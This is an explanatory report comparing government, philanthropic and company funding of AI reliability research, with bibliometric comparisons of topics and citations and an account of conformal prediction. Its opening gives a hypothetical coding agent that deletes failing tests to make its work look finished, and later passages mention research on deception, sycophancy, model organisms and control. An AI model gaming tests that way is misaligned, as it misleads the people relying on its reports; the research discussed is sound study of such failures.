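# What publicly funded research contributes to AI reliability compared with company labs

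## Who pays for research on AI reliability, and how much?

An AI system is reliable to the degree that it does what its makers and users want, including when inputs are unusual, when someone attacks it, and over long use. Official programmes usually call this "trustworthiness" or "safety". Alignment is the part of reliability that concerns whether a model pursues what its developers and users intend. A self-driving car that misreads a snow-covered sign is unreliable but not misaligned. A coding agent that deletes failing tests to make its work look finished is arguably both unreliable and misaligned.

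Governments and companies both pay for research on AI reliability. Publicly funded research is work that a government pays for, whether it happens in a university, a non-profit, a firm or a state body. Academic research is a different category, since a professor's grant may well come from a company or a foundation. A company lab is the research staff of a firm that builds frontier models (the most capable current general-purpose models, released or not). Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI are the usual examples. Whether public money buys anything these labs would not have supplied anyway depends partly on how much of it there is, and the amounts are harder to work out than one might expect.

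### Four channels

The oldest channel is the open grant. An agency publishes a call, researchers propose projects, reviewers pick some of them, and the funded researchers have a lot of freedom in how they proceed.

In a mission programme, a director first decides what should exist when the funding ends, then splits the job into parts and finds a team for each. The model for this is DARPA, the research agency of the US Defense Department. Its GARD programme, which began in 2019, paid teams to defend machine-learning systems against inputs that attackers design to fool them. Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) works in much the same way.

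Government AI institutes are state bodies that test and study advanced AI with their own staff. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a directorate of the science ministry, describes itself as the first state-backed organisation of its kind. The US counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (US CAISI).

The remaining funding comes from AI companies, which pay for their own safety teams out of revenue and investors' capital. These teams work mostly on their employer's models, and no outside reviewer has to approve their topics.

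These channels overlap. UK AISI employs researchers and also awards grants. Charitable foundations, which are not one of the four channels, fund several of them.

### Safe Learning-Enabled Systems

In February 2023, the US National Science Foundation (NSF), the main federal funder of university computer science, opened a call for research on systems with machine-learning components, such as chatbots or power-grid controllers. In *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023), NSF planned to spend $20 million over two fiscal years on about nine awards a year. Smaller projects could request up to $800,000 over three years, and larger ones up to $1.5 million over four. Only American universities and non-profit research organisations could apply, so company labs could not lead projects.

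The NSF required applicants to state in plain English what safety meant for the whole system, from input to action, and to list the assumptions about the environment under which it would hold. They also had to back the claim with rigorous evidence. The strongest such evidence is a guarantee, a mathematical statement that a system meets a stated property under stated assumptions. The NSF conceded that proving this for every possible input "may be difficult, if not impossible", and accepted evidence from realistic but pessimistic test conditions instead. It also ruled out research on securing systems against adversaries. This is a large exclusion if resistance to attack counts as part of reliability, and it makes the programme's scope narrower than its title suggests.

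The first awards came to $10.9 million for 11 projects, or just under $1 million each. According to the NSF, a Princeton team set out to build a system that monitors a robot or self-driving car and intervenes before the machine does something unsafe. The University of Virginia's project was to stress-test driving software in rare but realistic scenarios, and Harvard's was to work on theory for generative AI. An award of about $1 million, spread over three or four years, supports a professor's time and a few doctoral students.

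Some of the money was private. The NSF ran the programme with Open Philanthropy, a large American grantmaker since renamed Coefficient Giving, and Good Ventures, the foundation that supplies most of Open Philanthropy's funds. Open Philanthropy recommended a $5 million grant to the NSF, which was to pass the money on to researchers. It is unclear from the published descriptions whether the $5 million was part of the $20 million, which would make the private share a quarter of the total, or was added to it, which would make the share a fifth. The call for proposals, now archived, barred employees of Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures from taking part in any proposal, even as unpaid collaborators.

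### The Alignment Project

UK AISI launched the Alignment Project, Britain's largest open call for alignment research, in July 2025. The UK government's grants listing, *The Alignment Project*, put the funding at £15 million and opened the call to applicants worldwide. The initial backers included British public bodies, the Canadian AI Safety Institute, the philanthropy Schmidt Sciences, Amazon Web Services and Anthropic. Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* reported that Amazon and Anthropic would supply computing resources and that private investors were offering venture capital for ideas with commercial potential.

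The AI Security Institute received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries, according to *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. Its staff shortlisted 101, helped those applicants refine their plans and budgets, and sent the full proposals to expert reviewers and a moderation board. The institute announced 60 awards in February 2026.

By then the fund had grown to £27 million. OpenAI put in £5.6 million, about a fifth of the total and nearly half of the £12 million in new money. Microsoft, Australia's AI safety institute and several charitable funds also joined. According to the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*, the 60 projects were spread over eight countries. They went well beyond computer science. Economists at Yale and MIT won funding to apply the theory of incentives and information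 to the control of AI systems. Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli at Stanford are testing a training procedure whose outcome should be easier to predict. LawZero, a non-profit founded by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, is building a system with one component that proposes hypotheses and another that checks them.

Fewer than one in thirteen applicants received funding. That ratio is weak evidence of unmet demand because anyone can apply. The 41 proposals rejected at the full-application stage are better evidence. Funding them at the average award of about £450,000 would have cost about £18 million more. This is an upper bound on unmet demand among proposals the institute had already screened, since reviewers presumably thought some of them were weak. It excludes anyone who would have applied the following year.

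The government said in February that a second round would open "this summer", and in March the AI Security Institute's *Our priority research areas* page still told applicants to expect it. By mid-August, the institute's *The Alignment Project* page called a similar programme in 2026 "unlikely", though the institute expected to run other academic grants. No later notice appears to have reversed this.

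Meanwhile, in June, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark (2026) reported in *Import AI 461* that members of UK AISI's alignment team had joined with Timaeus, a small group working on alignment theory, to form a non-profit called Sequent. It is now called Resolution, and its founders include Geoffrey Irving, who until then was UK AISI's chief scientist. Resolution says the UK AISI team had run the Alignment Project. The second round may have disappeared because the people who would have run it left, but the institute's notice gives no reason, and a change of budget or priorities could also explain it.

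On 24 October HM Treasury announced an additional £120 million for UK AISI, several times the cost of another round, in *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026), so a lack of money for the institute as a whole is not an obvious explanation. The Treasury said the money was for testing, research and technical standards, and did not mention grants to outsiders.

The AI Security Institute does have smaller schemes. Its *Grants* page describes a Challenge Fund, open from March 2025, that offers £50,000 to £200,000 per project, and 20 earlier awards for studying how AI failures might spread through finance, healthcare or energy grids. The Alignment Project's awards ran from £50,000 to £1 million. Counting schemes understates how much the loss of the larger one matters to a university group that wants to hire people for several years.

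### Safeguarded AI and the rest of the public money

ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme has more than twice the Alignment Project's funding and a much narrower aim. ARIA's *Funded projects* page lists a budget of £59 million. ARIA now describes the goal as using fleets of AI agents to model and verify critical systems, both software and the physical machinery that software controls.

This is a mission programme because its parts have to fit together. ARIA asked one group of teams, at universities including Oxford, York and Edinburgh, to define a mathematical language in which people, and later AI systems, can write a model of the relevant piece of the world, a specification of what must or must not happen in it, and a certificate. The certificate is an argument, easy for a computer to check, that a given controller operating in that modelled world meets the specification. Other teams build the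 software platform for this work or develop applications. ARIA wanted the theory teams to produce a single joint document, which is an unusual request to make of a couple of dozen academic groups and one that the NSF's programme never made of its grantees. Several of the theory projects have closed, others continue, and a cybersecurity track is still taking applications.

Spending £59 million on one approach is riskier than spreading money across sixty unrelated grants, because the whole programme depends on that approach working. Neither design is obviously the better use of public money, but adding the two budgets together hides this difference.

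Other British sums are harder to classify. In June 2026, *Oxford and UCL labs receive £60m AI funding boost* (Saran, 2026) reported awards for two university-led AI labs. The reasoning was that Britain cannot match large technology companies in cash and computing power and should spend differently. How much of the £60 million will go to reliability depends on what the labs choose to study. *Budget 2026* (Koopman, 2026) put the October budget's package at more than £700 million for "AI safety and British tech firms", but the Treasury's breakdown includes £165 million for biosecurity, £70 million for a centre that finds weaknesses in national infrastructure and £60 million for investment in British AI companies. The package's £120 million for UK AISI is the part that most clearly pays for research on whether AI systems behave as intended.

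Even that is a generous reading, because the institute's work covers more than reliability. In *Reflections on AISI*, Irving recalls that alignment eventually took up about 20 per cent of the technical advising, while the other 80 per cent went to most of the institute's remaining research teams, with a focus on catastrophic risk. Some of the institute's research examines what AI systems can do, including for people who want to misuse them, rather than whether the systems are dependable.

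Elsewhere the sums are smaller or harder to isolate. Canada's 2024 budget gave C$50 million over five years to its AI safety institute, which then put some of the money into the British-led Alignment Project, so adding the two budgets together would count that money twice. Singapore built its institute on a university centre for "digital trust" that started in 2022 with S$50 million and also works on privacy technology. The European Union pays mostly through its general research programme, Horizon Europe, whose projects include ELSA, a network of institutions working on secure and safe AI. In China, universities and state-backed laboratories presented a joint safety association in 2025, but much of the research money comes from general science funding, and reliability work is hard to separate from other AI research.

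### What companies and foundations spend

Public funding is hard to compare with company spending because frontier developers have generally not published their safety research budgets. In the best-known commitment, OpenAI promised in July 2023 to give a new alignment team a fifth of the computing power the company had secured by then. It did not disclose the total, and it dissolved the team in May 2024.

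Disclosure would only partly help, because it is often unclear which spending counts as reliability research. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents built on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 devise training methods against ten failures, including deception and flattery of the user. The agents' best methods outperformed those of 28 experienced researchers, who had up to eight hours. The three did the work in a fellowship programme that Anthropic runs. An estimate of the study's cost would have to include the fellows' time, the human comparison group, the chips, and a great many calls to Anthropic's own model. Since a less deceptive model is also a better product, an accountant could truthfully classify much of this spending as product development.

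Companies also support some outside researchers, often in kind. In August 2026, Thinking Machines Lab offered up to $50,000 in credits on Tinker, its model-training service, for safety research on open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify (*Announcing Safety Research Grants*). Researchers cannot use the credits to pay a doctoral student's salary, and the credits presumably cost the company less than their face value.

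Foundations are more open about their totals. Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* lists commitments of $168 million for 2024 and $351 million for 2025, with over $1 billion expected for 2026. In August 2026 alone, the organisation committed $352 million. It approved $160 million for Resolution, the group that had left UK AISI. According to Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*, $108 million is firm and the other $52 million depends on hiring and the group's computing needs.

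The table compares the main sums. Its dollar figure for the Alignment Project uses the exchange rate implied by Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*, which gave £120 million as $161 million.

| Payer and purpose | Period | Sum | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| NSF, Safe Learning-Enabled Systems | fiscal 2023 and 2024 | $20m planned | Grants to US universities and non-profits |
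| AI Security Institute and partners, Alignment Project | 2025 to 2026 | £27m (about $36m) | Alignment research, with private money included |
| ARIA, Safeguarded AI | several years | £59m (about $79m) | One programme on formal verification |
| HM Treasury, addition for UK AISI | announced October 2026 | £120m ($161m) | Testing, research and standards |
| Coefficient Giving, AI portfolio | 2025 | $351m | Technical safety, security and training people for the field |
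| Resolution, grant from Coefficient Giving | 2026 | $160m, part conditional | One alignment organisation |

Coefficient Giving's grant to Resolution, a new non-profit, is more than four times the size of the whole Alignment Project and about equal to the funding added in October for Britain's institute. Resolution says its grant took six weeks from first conversation to confirmation, while the Alignment Project took about seven months from launch to awards. Part of the difference is that the Alignment Project ran an open competition and had to read 800 applications, while Coefficient Giving could back a team it believed in without holding one.

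Philanthropy's lead over government funding is recent. When the Alignment Project began, Transformer estimated that its own main funder, Open Philanthropy, had put only about $12 million into technical alignment and oversight projects in 2024 (the outlet disclosed the relationship). Britain's £15 million therefore looked like a substantial addition. That $12 million and the $168 million for the same year are both estimates of the same donor's giving. Both can be right, because the larger figure includes security work and building a research community, while the smaller covers only a particular kind of technical project. Comparing a government's broad total with a foundation's narrow one, or the reverse, can make either side look negligible. Still, with $1 billion expected in 2026, philanthropy would be the smaller funder again only under a very narrow definition of the spending.

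### Mixed funding

All this makes it hard to say what public money achieved. A mathematician with an Alignment Project award, for example, is paid from a fund that holds money from the British and Australian governments, OpenAI and several charities. The experiments may run on credits from a cloud company or a model developer. A UK AISI researcher may have helped shape the proposal and may keep advising during the work. If the mathematician proves something useful, both the institute and OpenAI can fairly list it among their results, the institute as publicly funded research and OpenAI as outside research it supported. The public announcements give a separate figure only for OpenAI's contribution, so readers can't work out even the British government's share of the cash.

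Donations in kind complicate matters further. Britain's new AI Biosecurity Lab, part of the October package, will have £100 million of public money and up to £200 million in model credits from OpenAI and Anthropic. The lab's subject is biological threats, so it lies outside reliability research proper, but it shows how far the proportions can tip. Measured at face value, the private contribution to this public laboratory could be twice the government's. (Whether such arrangements influence what researchers choose to report is a question about independence and needs evidence of its own.)

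The amounts spent do not show what would have happened without the public programme. UK AISI tells Challenge Fund applicants to propose work "that would not otherwise occur without this funding", which is the right test, though applicants have every incentive to say they pass it. It is unclear how the Alignment Project would fare on this test. Mia Glaese, a vice-president of research at OpenAI, said the company's contribution "complements our internal alignment work". If OpenAI would have given the £5.6 million to outside researchers anyway, the British programme helped decide whom to fund but did not bring in extra money. If OpenAI gave because a government had already built a credible selection process, the public spending attracted private money that would have gone elsewhere, and should get credit for that money too.

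Researchers also move between these funding channels. Irving worked at OpenAI, Google Brain and DeepMind before joining the British institute, and has now gone to Resolution, which has a single philanthropic funder. Some of what Resolution publishes will probably rest on ideas its staff developed while on a government salary, and the acknowledgements in its papers won't show how much.

A workable convention is to call research publicly funded if a government put money into it and a public body had a say in choosing the project, and to name any other funders. Safe Learning-Enabled Systems and the Alignment Project both count as publicly funded under this convention, although they also have private donors. Resolution does not, even though much of its founding team came directly from the British government.

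## Which topics do universities and company labs study, and whose work is cited?

Published papers are better evidence of what researchers studied than grant announcements, which list only what they plan to study. Several groups have counted these papers. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) compares universities with companies most directly. It covers 9,439 papers on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025, of which 1,178 concerned safety or reliability. The papers came from five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) and six American universities (Carnegie Mellon, MIT, New York University, Stanford, Berkeley and the University of Washington).

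### Collecting and sorting the papers

The team searched OpenAlex, an open database of research, for titles and abstracts with terms such as "language model", "transformer" or "GPT". OpenAlex has no Anthropic papers, so they took Anthropic's and OpenAI's research, including research blog posts, from the companies' websites and counted all of it as generative AI. They did not do this for Meta, so they probably undercount its work.

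To find the safety papers, the team first kept every paper whose title or abstract contained a word from a long list, which included "alignment", "robustness", "control", "testing" and "evaluation". About half the papers passed, which is unsurprising because many machine-learning papers evaluate something. A small OpenAI language model then checked these papers and rejected most of them. The model also put each remaining paper into one of eight categories, including alignment, testing and evaluation, ethics and bias, interpretability, and risks after deployment. The team give the model's name in three different ways, so it is unclear which model did which step.

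Many papers have authors at several institutions, so the team divided credit for each paper according to each institution's share of its authors. If two of a paper's four authors work at OpenAI, OpenAI gets credit for half the paper and half its citations. This adjustment cuts the totals by nearly half, to 3,578 university papers and 1,527 company papers.

Before this adjustment, safety and reliability papers make up 11.5 per cent of the university papers in the dataset (795 of 6,899) and 15 per cent of the company papers (383 of 2,540). The table that describes the dataset also has a row labelled "All Generative AI", with 6,104 university and 2,157 company papers. Despite its label, this row must exclude the safety papers, because the two rows add up to 9,439, the whole dataset. Dividing the safety counts by the counts in this row therefore gives shares that are too high, 13 per cent for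 universities and 18 per cent for companies.

### Topics

After the adjustment for authorship, 438 of the universities' 3,578 papers, or about 12 per cent, were on safety and reliability. The companies published 255 such papers out of 1,527, or about 17 per cent, though Strauss and colleagues give the figure as 16. The universities therefore published more safety papers, but safety made up a somewhat larger share of the companies' work.

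I would not be surprised if the denominator explained part of that difference.

The share of a company's published research that is about safety will rise if the company stops publishing its work on making models more capable, even if its safety team does nothing new. Strauss and colleagues found that Google DeepMind's published output fell steeply between 2023 and 2024, and thought the company might be holding research back for competitive reasons.

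Within safety, the companies concentrated on alignment and on testing models before release. They published little on policy, risks after deployment or the safety of AI agents. Part of this pattern comes from how Strauss and colleagues labeled the papers. Each paper could have only one label, and they defined alignment as pre-deployment work, so work prompted by complaints from real users could easily count as pre-deployment. For example, several papers on sycophancy, the tendency of chatbots to agree with the user, were labeled as alignment, although the definition of post-deployment risks also mentions sycophancy.

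For the testing category, the team asked two stronger models to pick out papers on systems in real use. Only about 15 to 35 per cent of the papers in this category dealt with such systems in any substance, apparently with little difference between universities and companies. This result, reported in a footnote, matters for anyone who expects universities to study what companies neglect, because academics in this sample also tested models mostly in the laboratory.

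Universities and company labs differ most clearly in how much they study ethics and bias, including whether a model used in hiring or medical triage makes more errors for one group than for another. Strauss and colleagues say in their summary that only academic researchers now give this topic attention, but in the body of the paper they say only that it is far more prominent in academic work.

Some of that division may come from a split between research communities and have little to do with employers. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, mapped co-authorship across 6,442 papers at twelve conferences and found that more than 80 per cent of collaborations were within either safety or ethics. If companies hire mainly from the safety community, they will publish little on ethics even if nobody decided to avoid it.

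### High-risk uses

Strauss and colleagues also searched titles and abstracts for words related to risky uses and behaviours. About 217 university papers (6 per cent of the universities' generative AI research) and 67 company papers (4 per cent of the companies') matched. The table gives their counts, adjusted for authorship. The last column combines both groups and gives the share of matching papers that fell in the safety and reliability set.

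| Area | University papers | Company papers | University papers per company paper | Share on safety or reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 53 | 9 | 5.9 | 26% |
| Misinformation | 53 | 8 | 6.6 | 38% |
| Finance | 36 | 9 | 4.0 | 18% |
| Accuracy | 28 | 24 | 1.2 | 55% |
| Persuasion, sycophancy and similar | 16 | 6 | 2.7 | 38% |
| Advertising and hiring | 16 | 5 | 3.2 | 28% |
| Disclosure and auditing | 15 | 7 | 2.1 | 85% |
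| Copyright | 3 | 2 | 1.5 | 94% |

Across all topics, universities published 2.3 papers for every company paper, so medicine and misinformation stand out as areas that companies neglected. Companies gave more attention to accuracy, which covers hallucinations (confident false statements) and coding errors. A chatbot that makes things up loses customers, so a company has reason to work on the problem even without outside funding. It has less reason to publish a study of what happened to patients when a hospital used the chatbot.

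These counts are weaker evidence about reliability than they look. Only about 16 of the 62 medical papers (26 per cent), from eleven institutions over five years, are about safety, so the full count makes the research on medical reliability look larger than it is. The search terms make it look smaller, because the only ones listed for medicine were "hospital", "health insurance" and "clinician". A paper on diagnosis whose abstract used only "doctor" and "patient" would not match. The published numbers don't show which effect is bigger.

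Many researchers outside companies also neglect real use. Silva and Oduro (2026), in *Whose Safety?*, used language models to classify 69,290 papers from ten leading conferences between 2020 and 2025. Of the 2,182 they counted as AI safety, 0.8 per cent drew evidence from deployed systems and 1.1 per cent from studies of people, while 94 per cent relied on automated metrics. The shares for ethics papers were higher but still small, at 4.8 per cent for deployed systems and 10.5 per cent for studies of people.

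University researchers probably wrote most of these conference papers. Hao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research*, studied papers on large general-purpose models at eight conferences, most of them also in Silva and Oduro's set. They found 4,851 papers with a senior author at a university and 1,425 with one at a company. Academics rarely see records of how people use commercial systems, which is likely one reason for the missing evidence. Strauss and colleagues therefore want companies to open some of that data to vetted researchers.

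### Citations

Company papers attract many more citations than university papers. The five companies' generative AI papers, including those on safety, averaged 78 citations, compared with 22 for the six universities' papers. Strauss and colleagues don't give an average for safety papers alone, but Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each had far more total citations for safety and reliability work than any university in the sample.

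Average citations per paper vary widely between companies. OpenAI's papers averaged 278 and Meta's 196, while Microsoft's averaged 32, barely more than the University of Washington's 30. A single paper can also shift these averages. Strauss and colleagues noticed that their data lacked the roughly 13,000 citations of OpenAI's 2022 paper on training models to follow instructions with human feedback. Including them would raise the company average from 78 to about 87 and OpenAI's from 278 to about 480.

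That paper illustrates why citations are a poor measure of who makes AI more reliable. It described a method that OpenAI later used for ChatGPT. Some researchers cite it as a contribution to alignment, but others cite it because they used the method or needed a reference for how chatbots work. Citations from users probably explain much of Meta's average too. Hao and colleagues found that researchers used Meta's Llama models most, and anyone who uses a model normally cites the paper that introduced it. Companies also have their own models months before anyone else does, so they often write the first paper on a new behaviour, which later papers then cite.

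Strauss and colleagues checked whether company papers are cited more because companies choose more popular topics. With topic held constant, a company paper had around a 9 per cent chance of being among the most-cited 1 per cent, compared with 2 per cent or less for a university paper. Choice of topic can't explain the whole lead, but the regression does not separate the effects of better research, better-known authors and more computing power.

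Universities do better under a broader definition and a different measure. In *Still a drop in the bucket* (2025), the Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), a Georgetown University project that tracks research, counted about 45,000 articles on AI safety published between 2018 and 2023. Google, Carnegie Mellon and Stanford published the most. When ETO counted only the most-cited tenth of each year's articles, Carnegie Mellon came first. This measure counts an article with 13,000 citations the same as one that just reaches the top tenth, so a few famous papers can't give an institution a high rank.

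### Missing work

The choice of universities is a bigger problem than the citations for judging what public money contributes. The six elite American universities in the sample do not represent publicly funded research, because four are private and researchers at all six take money from companies and foundations as well as from government. The sample has no government AI institute and no university outside the United States, so it leaves out UK AISI's own staff and ARIA's university teams. It is also limited to generative AI, so much of what the NSF funded under Safe Learning-Enabled Systems, such as the work on robots and driving software, would probably fall outside it even if Stanford or Berkeley had done the work.

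The count of company research is incomplete too. Strauss and colleagues left out system cards, the documents in which a company describes a new model and its testing. These cover some of the subjects that look neglected in the papers, including persuasion. The count also can't include unpublished company research.

The data are also going out of date quickly. Silva and Oduro found 1,282 safety papers at the ten conferences they studied in 2025, more than in the previous five years combined. Safety's share of all accepted papers rose from 0.5 per cent in 2020 to 6.4 per cent in 2025, when it overtook ethics. A comparison that stops in March 2025 misses much of this growth and can't show whether companies have since published more on agents.

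Silva and Oduro checked their language model's sorting by having a second model repeat the classification on samples. The two models agreed 85 per cent of the time on whether safety or ethics was a real aim of a paper, but they judged that it was for most papers, so much of the agreement could be chance. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for this, was 0.46, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. One of the researchers reviewed the labels on which the models disagreed and sided with the main model 73 per cent of the time. Strauss and colleagues describe no comparable check.

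Definitions affect the totals even more than labelling errors do. Silva and Oduro limited "safety" to highly capable systems and put the robustness of narrower or already deployed models in a separate class, which they did not analyse further. Anyone who counts dependable behaviour under unusual inputs as part of reliability would have to add that class to the totals.

### Topics that companies leave to others

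Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024), researchers at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, tried to predict which topics would need outside money. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* sorts 80 papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024. Thirty-one were about making better use of human feedback in training, and 19 were about mechanistic interpretability, which tries to translate a model's internal numbers into concepts people can understand. Only one was about model organisms, which are models deliberately trained to misbehave so that researchers can test remedies. None dealt with the safety of several AI systems interacting, or with control, meaning safeguards that should work even if the model is misaligned.

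Since companies don't publish everything, Delaney and colleagues also considered how much studying each topic would help a company's reputation, its compliance with regulation and the usefulness of its products. Companies have a strong incentive to study training on human feedback, for example, because it also makes a chatbot more helpful. Delaney and colleagues concluded that three areas might progress slowly without support from governments, charities or universities: model organisms, multi-agent safety and "safety by design", which includes formal proofs that a system will behave in certain ways.

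The paper is now more useful as history than as a guide to what companies do. Its results were also uncertain when it came out. The team corrected an earlier version after a coding error left out relevant papers, and they searched only company websites and preprints with particular words in the title. They found 80 papers in all, so two or three more could change the ranking of the smaller topics.

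Still, the prediction allows a rough test of whether academics move into the gaps that companies leave, and at conferences, at least, they mostly haven't. Silva and Oduro's 2,182 safety papers include 3 on model organisms, 2 on control and 19 on multi-agent safety, compared with 761 on interpretability, 422 on red-teaming (attacking a model to find its weaknesses) and 398 on alignment training. Some work on the rarer topics appears only as preprints or blog posts, so the true numbers are higher. But the conference papers, most of them probably from universities, concentrate on much the same topics as the company labs. An agency that wants academics to work on something else may have to ask for it, as ARIA did with formal verification.

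More recent counts of company research are of limited use. Finke (2026), in *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?*, had a Google model classify the titles of 59 OpenAI posts, 86 Anthropic posts and 233 Google DeepMind papers published up to the end of 2025. Anthropic's safety share had fallen clearly, OpenAI's had risen, and Google DeepMind's had risen slightly. Commenters on a cross-posted version soon pointed out that the count had missed many Anthropic safety posts, which appear on a separate alignment site, and that Google DeepMind publishes a lot of science unrelated to chatbots, which lowers its safety share. One commenter also argued that the companies publish little of their work on improving language models, so outsiders can't calculate what fraction of their language-model research is about safety. Finke agreed to add the missing Anthropic posts in a second version but doubted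 this last objection, expecting at least the successful results to appear after six months or so. The cross-posted version did include a warning that the count was accurate but had a dubious connection to the thing of interest.

Counting staff would avoid the publication problem, but someone would still have to decide which employees to include. In the Bloomberg column *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't*, Olson (2026) suggested, based on a rough estimate, that the people working on AI safety "might fit on a single transatlantic flight".

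### Sorting papers by funder

An author's employer doesn't reliably show who paid for the work. In *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact*, Gnewuch, Ruas and colleagues (2025) cite an earlier study in which 59 per cent of papers on AI's ethical and social implications in leading journals had at least one author with financial ties to a large technology company. They identified funding from the acknowledgements of 49,811 papers from ten AI conferences between 2018 and 2022. Of these, 25,190 had public or non-profit funding, 4,801 had company funding and 19,820 named no funder.

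The median company-funded paper had 86 citations, compared with 44 for papers with public or non-profit funding and 10 for papers that named no funder. The averages for the first two groups were 304 and 171. Company-funded papers were therefore cited roughly twice as often as publicly or non-profit-funded ones, a smaller gap than the more than three to one that Strauss and colleagues found when they compared employers. The two samples differ in years and subject, so the gap may not be smaller because papers were grouped by funder instead of employer.

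Gnewuch and colleagues also report that 12 per cent of company-funded papers were highly cited, against 4 per cent of those with public or non-profit money, but this overstates the difference because the two groups had different thresholds. The percentages match each group's h-index divided by its number of papers. The h-index is the largest number *n* for which *n* papers have at least *n* citations each, and it tends to be higher for a larger group. A paper with public or non-profit funding therefore needed 893 citations to count as highly cited, while a company-funded one needed only 570. The team also report a correlation of 0.133 between funding type and citations, and say that funding accounts for 13.3 per cent of the variation. If 0.133 is an ordinary correlation coefficient, the right figure is its square, which is under 2 per cent.

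Some of the 19,820 papers with no named funder are presumably company papers, because researchers employed by companies usually have no grant to acknowledge.

Hao and colleagues separated government from foundation funding, but could identify the type of funder for only 998 papers, about 15 per cent of their set. Governments had supported 848 of these, companies 291 and foundations 102, with some papers in more than one group. A language model extracted this information and may have missed a lot. In a check of 312 papers, it found the number of graphics chips used for 116 papers, while human readers found it for 172.

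Neither study separates safety from the rest of AI research, and no published study appears to sort safety or reliability papers by whether a government, a company or a charity paid for them. Someone could do this by searching the acknowledgements of the 2,182 papers that Silva and Oduro identified. But a paper that listed only the Alignment Project as a funder would look purely publicly funded, even though some of that fund's money comes from OpenAI.

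## What have public grants produced that makes AI more reliable?

Acknowledgements in papers are too incomplete to sort the whole field by funder, but they show who paid for some of its best-known methods. The most distinctive academic contribution is a group of methods with guarantees, including the kind of formal proof that Delaney and colleagues expected to progress slowly without outside funding.

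Three methods for making AI more reliable have large research literatures. Conformal prediction attaches a known error rate to a model's answers. Randomized smoothing proves that small changes to an input cannot alter a classifier's decision. Neural-network verification proves that a network behaves as required for every input in a given range. All three developed mainly in universities, but only the verification papers clearly acknowledge government funding.

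### Conformal prediction

A model that reads medical scans usually gives each possible diagnosis a confidence between 0 and 1, but it may be wrong half the time when its confidence is, say, 0.9. Conformal prediction corrects for this without changing the model. It needs some labelled examples that the model did not see in training, and it produces a set of answers for each new case instead of one.

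*A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (Angelopoulos and Bates, 2021) sets out the standard procedure. Each labelled example gets a score that is high when the model did badly, such as 1 minus its confidence in the correct answer. The threshold is the ⌈(*n* + 1)(1 − *a*)⌉-th smallest of the *n* scores, where *a* is the error rate the user will tolerate and the half-brackets mean rounding up. For a new case, the procedure keeps every answer whose score is at or below the threshold.

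If a hospital has 999 labelled scans and tolerates an error rate of 0.1, the threshold is the 900th smallest score, because (999 + 1) × 0.9 = 900. If that score is 0.83, the set for a new patient contains every diagnosis with a model confidence of at least 0.17. This set has at least a 90 per cent chance of containing the correct diagnosis. It might contain one diagnosis for an easy scan and four for a hard one.

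The guarantee can be proved by ranking the new patient's score for the correct, still unknown diagnosis alongside the other 999 scores. If the new scan comes from the same source as the old ones, its score is equally likely to hold any rank from 1 to 1,000. The score is at or below the threshold whenever its rank is 900 or lower, which has a 90% probability. This proof doesn't depend on the model, so even a model that guesses at random gets the same guarantee, although its sets will contain most of the possible diagnoses and be too large to be useful.

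The 90 per cent is an average over all patients. If nine patients in ten have a common condition and the sets are right for 93 per cent of them, the average can still be 90 per cent when the sets are right for only 63 per cent of the rest. Angelopoulos and Bates cite proofs that no method can guarantee 90 per cent for every kind of case without making assumptions about the data. The figure is also an average over possible calibration sets. With 999 calibration examples, the true coverage of a given threshold will typically be within about a percentage point of 90 per cent.

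A change in the data does more damage. If the hospital buys a new scanner that produces grainier images, the model may become less confident in correct diagnoses. New patients' scores then tend to be higher, so a new score is no longer equally likely to hold any rank. If 30 per cent of the new scores exceed 0.83, coverage falls to 70 per cent, and a doctor could not tell this from the sets. One method statisticians have developed to correct for this reweights the old examples to resemble the new patients, which works if someone knows how the patients or images have changed. Another keeps adjusting the threshold as correct answers come in. Just after an unexpected change, a user may not have the information either method needs.

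Researchers have adapted the method to language models. The usual version, which *Differentiable Conformal Training for LLM Reasoning Factuality* (2026) traces to 2024 work by Mohri and Hashimoto, splits an answer into factual claims, gives each one a risk score, and deletes those above a threshold. Researchers set the threshold using answers that people or software have already checked, so that what remains has a chosen probability of being free of errors. *Adaptive Conformal Prediction for Improving Factuality of Generations by Large Language Models* (2026) applies the idea to long answers and multiple-choice questions. Its guarantee is again an average, so a chatbot could meet the target overall while doing badly on, say, questions about rare diseases.

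A system can meet such a target by deleting every claim, since the resulting answer contains no errors, but that answer is useless. *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?* (2026) reports that accuracy could also fall below the target, especially a high one, in an experiment where the calibration claims came from GPT-4 and the answers to be filtered came from Qwen3-4B, a small open-weight model. Some scoring methods that check whether a source text supports each claim seemed to hold up better, but far less correct material survived the filter.

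That result makes the method hard to use in a chatbot, because developers replace their models often and users keep asking new kinds of questions, so a threshold from last month may already be out of date. According to *Two-Sided Conformal Evidence Sets for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026), the guarantee for systems that look up documents before they answer also loses its basis if the search fails to find the right evidence, and a stricter threshold cannot make up for an unreliable scoring method.

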